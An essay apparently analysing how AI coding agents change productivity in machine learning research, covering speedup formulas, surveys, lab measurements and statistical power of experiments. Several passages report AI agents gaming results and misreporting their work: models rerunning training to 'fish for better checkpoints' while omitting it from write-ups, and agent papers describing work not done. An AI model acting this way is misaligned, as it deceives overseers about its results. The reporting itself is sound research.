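Under the elasticity model, output rises by a factor of g^ε, so the same increase in output can come from very different productivity gains. Suppose a country produces 41% more software after a new tool spreads. The tool has doubled productivity if the elasticity is 0.5, but raised it by only 26% if the elasticity is 1.5. If clients have a fixed list of projects, output won't change, and the gain will appear as shorter hours, earlier delivery or fewer staff.

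Employment totals have the same weakness. The number of computer workers more than doubled in the 1990s, the decade in which Brooks's forecast expired, but that growth isn't evidence for or against the forecast. It could reflect a large productivity gain with elastic demand, or a small gain while millions of people were buying their first computer.

Output per hour doesn't depend on the elasticity, since in the model it rises by exactly g. But the measure is only meaningful if the new output is comparable with the old, which is less likely when software gets cheaper. In the payroll example, 30 more firms buy a program when its price falls from the cost of 100 programmer-months to the cost of 50. Each of them values it at less than the old price, or it would have bought one already. Counting all 40 programs as equal therefore overstates how much the total value has grown. The same applies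 to the dashboards and single-use scripts that developers now have AI write.

A timed trial avoids this problem, because the output is fixed in advance, but it misses whatever benefit the 30 new payroll programs bring.

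## How machine learning researchers spend their time

If a tool writes a researcher's code in a tenth of the time, the effect on the whole project depends on how much of the researcher's time was spent writing code. Some of the work is engineering overhead, which is needed to run an experiment but doesn't itself answer the research question. The rest is mostly research judgment: choosing questions, designing experiments and deciding what results mean. These two kinds of work correspond roughly to Brooks's accidental and essential difficulty, but in practice they are hard to separate.

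### The steps of a project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns more from the same text if it sees the easy passages first. The work might divide like this:

| Step | Engineering overhead | Research judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Finding earlier papers | Guessing whether the order matters enough to be worth testing |
| Designing the experiment | Checking which models fit on the available machines | Choosing the baseline, the measure of "easy" and the number of seeds |
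| Preparing data | Converting file formats | Deciding which passages to leave out |
| Writing code | Loading and sorting the passages | Settling cases the design didn't cover |
| Fixing infrastructure | Restarting a run after a machine fails | Deciding whether the interrupted run still counts |
| Waiting for runs | Queueing for machines | Deciding whether to stop a run early |
| Analysing results | Collecting logs and drawing graphs | Deciding whether a gain is real and what caused it |
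| Writing up | Formatting and references | Deciding what the evidence supports |

Accidental and essential work are hard to separate on a timesheet because a single task can involve both. During data preparation, for example, a researcher may drop very long passages because they don't fit in memory. This gets around a hardware limit, but it can also weaken the contrast the experiment is supposed to test, since long passages are often the hard ones.

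Debugging is similar. If the model suddenly gets worse halfway through training, the cause could be a mistake in the sorting code or the start of the hard passages. The researcher investigates both the same way, and learns only afterwards whether they spent the afternoon tracking down a bug or making a discovery.

### Data scientists and the 80% figure

The best-known claim about time use in the field is that data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data. They analyse an organisation's data and often train models on it, but most don't research machine learning itself.

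The evidence that cleaning data takes 80% of the effort is weak. In a 2003 textbook, Tamraparni Dasu and Theodore Johnson wrote that in their experience exploring and cleaning data together made up 80% of the effort. Their estimate wasn't for cleaning alone, because it included exploration, which involves a lot of judgment. In 2014 the New York Times gave a range of 50% to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates.

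In 2016 CrowdFlower, a company that sold data preparation services, surveyed about 80 data scientists and published figures of 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting it. People added these together to get 80%. But CrowdFlower described the 60% as the share of data scientists who spent the most time on cleaning, which is different from the share of their hours spent on it. Someone who spent 30% of the week on cleaning and less on each other task would count towards the 60%.

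Anaconda, which distributes data science software, got a lower figure from a much larger survey in 2020, in which respondents estimated that they spent about 45% of their time loading and cleaning data. If that is right, eliminating this work would speed them up by a factor of 1.8, compared with 5 if the share were 80%. Time use also differs greatly between jobs, which an average doesn't show. Miryung Kim and colleagues surveyed 793 data scientists at Microsoft and found nine groups with distinct patterns of time use, including people who mostly prepared data and others who mostly built the systems for handling it.

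None of these figures transfers easily to research. An academic testing a new training method often uses a public dataset that somebody else has cleaned. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, can have whole teams working on data, so the share of time a person spends on data depends on their team.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). They said that high-level planning took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to whether a project was productive, and that writing prototypes and monitoring training runs took much more time.

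All eight participants expected AI to automate mainly implementation, such as coding and debugging, over the following five years. They thought forming hypotheses and analysing results would be harder to automate. Two expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a written description, which could automate half or more of their work, based on how they described their time. But one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

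Eight people are too few to establish a typical share, and they described their weeks from memory. Owen recommended measuring the time spent on each task next. He also reported that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation closely. If so, someone who hands all the coding to an agent may have to spend some of the saved time learning what it did.

Academics also have administrative work. In a 2018 survey, people leading federally funded research projects in the United States, across all fields, said that administrative requirements took about 44% of their research time. A doctoral student in the same laboratory might instead spend most of the week coding.

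Records of AI use hint at which tasks academics want help with. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics in seven fields, including computer science, sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. That share may not match the share of working time spent on them, since people may use a chatbot for reading and another tool for coding. After about a third of their requests, the scientists also sent follow-ups to clarify, check or revise the answer, which takes time too.

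### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its research staff use coding agents. It classified the agents' output using a list of more than sixty tasks from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). The list divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents had mostly written research and infrastructure code in January. By August, staff were using them more for every kind of work, and their use for technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. These figures are shares of tokens, so they may understate planning, since a decision that takes a researcher a week may fit in one paragraph.

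The clearest sign of saved overhead is a drop in requests for help with infrastructure. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell. Before agents, these problems took up the time of both the person who was stuck and the person who helped.

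Agents have also quickly become better at the routine work of repeating other people's experiments. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

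By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures running time, not the amount of work done. Of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents completed the research tasks they were given unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. It ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

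Both of those are engineering tasks, so agents' success doesn't depend only on whether a task is overhead or judgment. The 2024 interviews had also suggested this. Participants considered monitoring repetitive and fairly easy to automate, but were unsure about performance engineering (making a large system run faster or use less memory), which serving code needs a lot of.

A success rate is not a speedup either, because somebody has to describe the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Describing it to an agent and checking the outcome takes 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand:

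| Agent's success rate | Average human hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| 46% | 2.37 | 1.27 |
| 25% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With these invented times, an agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts saves no time. In practice, a failed attempt may leave useful code, or a hint may make it succeed, so the table somewhat understates the time saved. It still suggests why doubling the success rate can matter more than it sounds, since at March's rate of 23% the agents would have slightly slowed this researcher down.

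AI agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users ran up $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but it could have used the computing power for experiments.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's own model, Claude, led about 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

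"Led" means level 4 ("leads") on the scale Epoch AI uses to rate each task in its task list. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI system completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction.

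IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its finest tier. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but no category reached level 5.

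The method covers far more tasks than interviews could, but Claude was grading its own contribution, and Epoch AI describes its scale as quite subjective even when people apply it. Written records may also miss some of the human share, because an agent's work leaves a complete log while a researcher who changes the plan after a walk may leave only one line in Slack.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much time Anthropic's staff saved, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with different speedups. Suppose the shares refer to hours of work before AI. Claude leads on 26% of the work (level 4), collaborates on 64% (level 3) and saves no time on the other 10%. If level 4 tasks now take a tenth of the old time and level 3 tasks take half, the speedup is 2.2. If level 4 tasks take a third of the old time and level 3 tasks take four-fifths, the speedup is 1.4.

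### A worked estimate for one project

The speedup formula needs one more term for machine learning, because part of a project's elapsed time goes on waiting for computers. Let w be the share of elapsed time in which the researcher waits and can't usefully do anything else, h the share spent on engineering overhead and j the share spent on research judgment. The three add up to 1. If a coding tool makes overhead k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

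speedup = 1 / (w + j + h/k)

No source gives reliable values for these shares, so the values below are assumptions. Overhead takes either 40% or 70% of the researcher's active time, and waiting takes 0%, 30% or 50% of the elapsed time.

| Overhead, share of active time | Waiting, share of elapsed time | Overhead 5 times as fast | Overhead cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 30% | 1.29 | 1.39 |
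| 40% | 50% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.39 | 1.54 |

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 30 days of waiting and 70 days of active work. If 70% of the active work is overhead, the project has 49 days of overhead and 21 of judgment. A tool that does the overhead five times as fast would cut it to about 10 days, and the whole project to about 61. Waiting would then take up almost half of the project. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save another 10 days, while halving the waiting would save 15.

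Waiting probably matters most to academics who share a small cluster. A frontier laboratory has many more machines, but its runs are larger and its researchers still compete for computing time. OpenAI describes computing power as a limit that may become more important as other limits ease. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to coding agents.

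Coding tools can shorten some of the waiting, so the assumption that they don't is slightly too strict. A three-day run that doesn't crash still takes three days, but if a run crashes at 2 a.m., an agent can notice and restart it without waiting for somebody to wake up. Agents can also make training code more efficient, as in METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script. And a researcher with several projects can work on one while another runs. Each project takes as long as before, but the researcher finishes more in a year if there are enough machines for all the runs.

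### Working back from the amount of code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate researchers' productivity from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of the estimates that people he asked found reasonable.

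If research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, this eightfold rise in code would be impossible, because the ceiling of 1/(1 − a) would allow at most twice as much of everything, including code. The rise therefore means that researchers now use much more code for each hour of thinking, for instance by testing three versions of an idea instead of arguing for one.

Kwa's simplest model allows for this. It multiplies the amount of code, raised to the power of coding's share of time, by the amount of other work, raised to the power of the remaining share. If coding takes half the time and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work, partly because the increase in code happens to be eightfold.

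The result depends much more on whether a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 and the gain to about 2.1. Kwa's central guess was 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. Applying the same formula to Anthropic's later 45-fold increase gives 6.7, which mostly shows that the method badly needs a measure of what the code is for.

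Anthropic's estimate in April 2026 was more modest. Kwa quotes the company as saying that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of doubling the pace of its progress. The two estimates measure different things, because progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Kwa cites a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. Under that rule, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output makes progress 1.77 times as fast.

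Staff surveys are inconclusive. Anthropic employees surveyed in March 2026 gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in their own output. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report, provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's own assessment, published in November 2026, started from results instead of hours or lines of code. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

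The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed, largely from the redacted evidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

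METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

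METR's figures give a rough estimate of the overhead share, though the calculation relies on several guesses. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's rule implies that researchers must then be about 2.7 times as productive. If AI achieved this only by removing engineering overhead, that overhead must have taken up at least 63% of their time. Using the estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9 lowers the minimum to 40%.

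Those minimums are close to the two shares assumed in the worked estimate. They would be too high if AI also saved time on judgment, or if researchers gained by switching to projects that need more code, as Kwa's model implies. Benchmark scores may also rise faster than the quality of the research behind them, because most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, which make it easiest for agents and the people training them to tell whether a change has worked.

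## What stays hard in machine learning research when the tools are good

Suppose the researcher who wants to train a language model on easy passages first now has an agent that writes correct code in minutes and restarts crashed runs. Most of the engineering overhead is gone, but the researcher still has to choose which idea to test and find out whether it works. That remains hard because results can vary by chance, change with the size of the model, or rest on a score that measures the wrong thing.

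### Choosing questions worth testing

A research group can think of many more experiments than it can run. For example, an experiment on the order of training passages could go from easy to hard or from hard to easy, and "easy" could mean short, common or predictable. If a researcher's ideas work one time in five and ideas picked at random work one time in fifty, the researcher's judgment reduces the average number of tests per success from fifty to five. That saves as much as running every test with a tenth of the time and compute.

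In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents have this judgment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables has drifted from the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of AI use and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work.

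Both reviewers found that the agents' candidate ideas resembled the reviewers' own first approaches. But the agents soon dropped the best ideas. They tried the most ambitious one first, on a small or artificial dataset, and gave it up when the test failed, so they ended up with the weakest. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) similarly reports that, on Epoch AI's own work, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. So listing good questions seems easier than designing experiments to answer them, at least once somebody has framed the general problem. It is also harder to decide how much to test an idea before giving up on it, and the right amount depends partly on how noisy the tests are.

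### Telling a gain from chance

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from two different algorithms, with a gap between the groups that chance should produce about once in 600 tries. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is notoriously noisy, but all training varies somewhat with the seed.

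Statisticians can calculate how many runs a fair comparison needs. Suppose each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points, and the new method is truly better by δ = 0.2 points. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The variances of two independent averages add, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) explains, so the difference between the two methods' averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

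Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good methods, which means the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. They also commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as the power of the test. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

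n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.04 ≈ 98

The researcher needs about 98 runs of each method, or 196 in total. Other designs need fewer:

| Situation | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| True difference of 0.2 points, independent runs | 98 |
| True difference of 0.1 points | 392 |
| True difference of 0.5 points | 16 |
| Paired runs with a correlation of 0.5 | 49 |
| Paired runs with a correlation of 0.8 | 20 |
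| Four times as many test questions | 51 |

In a paired design, the researcher runs both methods with the same seed and data order, then takes the difference within each pair. If a lucky seed helps both methods, its effect cancels out. With a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the number of pairs needed is 98 × (1 − ρ). Pairing helps little if the new method changes training so much that a seed that is lucky for one method is no longer lucky for the other.

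The last row assumes that the 0.5 points of noise consist of 0.3 from training and 0.4 from a limited set of test questions (the squares add, so 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25). *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses this kind of breakdown for agents that move around maps. More test questions reduce only the noise from testing, so even with unlimited questions, the researcher in this example would need 35 runs of each method.

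How long this takes depends on the size of the model. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, which took about 16 hours each on a machine with eight AI chips. 196 such runs would keep one machine busy for 131 days. The models' scores varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so 17 runs of each method would be enough, which would take about 23 days. A tool that makes every run ten times cheaper lets a researcher detect differences about 3.2 times smaller for the same money, because the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

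With three runs of each method, the chance of detecting the 0.2-point gain is about 7%. Suppose 10 of a group's 100 ideas would each give such a gain and the other 90 do nothing. With three runs of each method, the group would on average detect fewer than one of the ten, and about two of the useless ideas would look like improvements. With 98 runs of each method, it would detect about eight of the ten, and about two useless ideas would still look like improvements. An agent that drops an idea because one small test shows no gain has therefore learned very little about it.

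Noise can also make a useless method look like an improvement. If somebody runs the method ten times and reports the best score, that score will be about 0.8 points above the method's true average when the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the noise, then a calculation like the one above. The researcher still has to choose δ, the smallest improvement worth detecting. Software can do the arithmetic and launch the runs, but it can't determine from the data whether an improvement of 0.2 points matters.

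### Results that hold in only one setting

A real gain can disappear when another team tries the method. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. They rebuilt the changes in one shared codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that did help were small, made the model larger or slower, or had first been developed in the same codebase.

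Programming mistakes probably don't explain the result. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. But the researchers deliberately kept the hyperparameters fixed, and some techniques may need different values to work.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. At 1.2 billion parameters, two beat the unmodified baseline after correction for the number of comparisons, and five were clearly worse. At 3 billion parameters, one of those two failed to train with any of three seeds. Among the changes that had seemed to help at the smaller size and finished training at the larger one, the ranking changed almost completely.

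That left one apparent winner, a one-line change called Softpick. This result is less certain than it looks, because the noise was estimated from only three baseline runs. Comparing the three Softpick runs with those three gives a p-value of 0.005. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the 19 comparisons raises it to 0.10, which isn't significant at the usual level.

Optimizers are a clearer example of why results fail to carry over. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of examples, and the standard one for language models has long been AdamW. Inventors of alternatives claimed to make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared eleven carefully tuned optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the speed of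 training a small model. Many of the claimed speedups had come from comparing a tuned new method with an untuned old one.

Some of the gain was real, but it shrank as models got larger. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A team that tested only small models would have overestimated the benefit for larger ones.

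*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS were far ahead on larger models, while Wen and colleagues favoured a family that includes Muon. Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. They had 128 chips, which work efficiently only with large batches, while the other team seems to have used one to eight chips and smaller batches. If Wen and colleagues are right, the best optimizer depends partly on how many chips a laboratory has.

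An untuned baseline is an accidental difficulty in comparing methods, because a tool could tune every method automatically. The effect of model size on the comparison is an essential difficulty, because it depends on the methods themselves and researchers have to measure it. They can test at several sizes and extrapolate, but a laboratory usually can't afford to train its largest model twice, once with each method, to check the extrapolation.

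### Parts that depend on one another

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and its number of rooms. Larger flats tend to have more rooms, so training splits the weight between the two. If somebody removes the number of rooms, retraining gives floor area more weight. A later error in the floor areas will distort the model's predictions more than it would have before.

A payroll programmer can replace the routine that calculates tax without touching the one for overtime, as long as the new routine returns the right answer. A trained model isn't divided into independent parts like this, because training sets all its parameters together. Engineers at Google named this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the maintenance costs that follow. *We Have No Idea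 How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) gives the example of changing the default value of one input from 0 to −1, which can drastically change how the whole system behaves.

The gains from two improvements may not add up when researchers combine them. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one change to the Transformer (QK-Norm) raised the average test score by 0.5 points and another (Selective Attention) by 0.4, but the two together raised it by only 0.2. This result is only suggestive, because the noise is about 0.2 points per run. Checking properly takes a lot of compute, since each combination of changes needs its own training runs.

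Technical debt usually means work that programmers have to do later because they took a shortcut. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that the word "debt" suggests somebody could pay it off, while these dependencies are part of what applied machine learning is. The objection is convincing for inputs that a model learns from together. It is less convincing for programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's maintainers, another problem Sculley and colleagues list, because requiring every program to register before it can read the output would solve most of that problem.

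### Scores that miss the goal

Researchers often judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss is easy to compute and usually falls as a model improves. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the Transformer with a component called Sigmoid Attention, the loss rose by only 2.4% while the average score on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 16 points, from 48% to 32%. Another change raised the loss by 3% but lowered the average score by only 6 points. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have thought both modified models were nearly as good as the baseline.

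Loss did track the test score for a third change, which raised loss by 13% and lowered the score about as much as one would expect from that. But researchers don't know in advance which kinds of change will break the link between loss and test score. The timing of a measurement can also mislead them. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers could swap ranks late in training, so a comparison halfway through could pick the wrong one.

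Sometimes a score reflects a fault in the experiment. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A simple check for blank answers would catch that mistake, but no check can establish whether the twelve tests, when run correctly, measure what people want from a language model.

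### Giving agents a whole project

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, trains a model on its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it. Epoch AI asked each model to beat a strong existing method, and gave it 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

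Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by reusing older methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

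Even when the idea is already known, making it work evidently takes judgment as well as code. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 received its full text in another test, but none of them matched the original result. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments.

The agents in the study by Kirgis et al. had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made forecasts had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed.

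The agents had also used AI systems to review their drafts, and these raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI system had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

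In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, mostly outside machine learning. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and wrote what a successful follow-up would have to show. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, knowing these conditions. None of the 135 papers met all of its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

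People had already chosen the questions and the criteria in that test, so poor choice of questions can't explain the failures. The grading was strict, since missing a single condition meant failure. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents being tested. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, far more than any other agent, and it is hard to tell how much of that lead came from judging its own work.

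Performance is improving quickly on some of these tasks. In Epoch AI's October test of its own work, the best models met 65% of the standards it sets for employees. In November, Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

### The case for cheap trials

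One can also read the same record as evidence that most of the difficulty is accidental. Softpick changes one line, and most of the changes that helped in the study by Narang and colleagues were small. If good ideas are often that simple, the slow part is finding out which ones work, and a system that can test thousands of simple ideas needs little judgment about which to try.

This already works where a clear score exists. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human baselines at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the AI system TTT-Discover made a piece of code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts said it used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but carried it out better.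 In May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* concluded that AI could already automate a major component of AI research and development.

A comparison of hit rates supports this view. If one in fifty random ideas works and one in five of a researcher's ideas does, running each test with a tenth of the compute makes up for the lack of judgment. Testing more ideas produces more false alarms, so each test has to be stricter. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm the same takes about 1.5 times as many runs per idea with fifty ideas as with five. Each run would therefore have to use about a fifteenth of the compute instead of a tenth, which is still feasible for small models.

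### The case for judgment

Quick trials can replace judgment only if they predict the result that matters. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, the optimizer Muon cut training time by 21%, a speedup of about 1.27 times. Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Running the small test a thousand more times would measure the speedup for small models more precisely, but it would add little evidence about large ones.

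Agents also don't always run all the experiments they can afford. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had money left over, and cheaper experiments would not have helped them see that their datasets were too small. Muon fits poorly with the view that good ideas are simple, because it came out of original mathematical work by people.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's authors, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that Amdahl's law may limit AI research too, with open-ended work as one of the slow parts. They expect fast gains on narrow, measurable goals such as efficiency, but not an explosion of progress. They acknowledge that they are known for this view and that it could have influenced how they ran the study. They also don't know how much of the progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research.

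The acceleration measured at Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up progress considerably without being good at open-ended research, though much of the measurement relies on benchmarks with clear answers.

### Proofs and experiments

AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that conceptual difficulty alone doesn't keep a problem out of AI's reach. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, after mathematicians had worked on it for more than 160 years. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Systems capable of this seem able to do more than the accidental part of intellectual work.

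But an open problem in mathematics is already stated, and a proof checker can reject a wrong step within seconds. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the faster progress it measured may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. In machine learning research, the closest thing to a proof checker is an experiment, which can take days and gives a noisy result that may not apply to a larger model.

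The proofs and the research tests therefore don't contradict each other, but they are hard to compare. Unreleased models produced some of the mathematical results, while Kirgis and colleagues used public models that newer ones have since replaced. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A gap that existed in public models in mid-2026 may be smaller in the laboratories' newest models.

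### What tools and computing power can remove

On present evidence, the difficulties fall into three classes:

| Difficulty | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Neither so far | Agents list good candidates but drop them too early; mass testing works only where trials are cheap and the score is trustworthy |
| Noise | Reducible by compute | More runs, larger test sets and paired designs all shrink it |
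| Results that depend on the codebase or on tuning | Removable by tools | Shared code and automatic tuning make comparisons fair |
| Results that depend on model size | Reducible by compute | Tests at several sizes help, up to the largest size a laboratory can afford to repeat |
| Entanglement | Reducible by compute | Retraining with different combinations reveals which parts interact |
| Scores that miss the goal | Neither so far | More tests help only if somebody has chosen the right ones |

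"Neither so far" describes the systems researchers have tested, and a model with better judgment could change it. Difficulties that compute can reduce may still take a lot of compute. At the noise level in the earlier example, a laboratory that wants to confirm a 0.1-point gain on a model that takes three days to train would need 784 runs, which would take more than six years if run one after another.

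Whether a difficulty is essential also depends on the goal. A team that must establish a 0.2-point gain has to deal with noise whatever tools it has. Noise hardly matters if the team cares only about gains of a full point, because about four runs of each method are enough to establish one.
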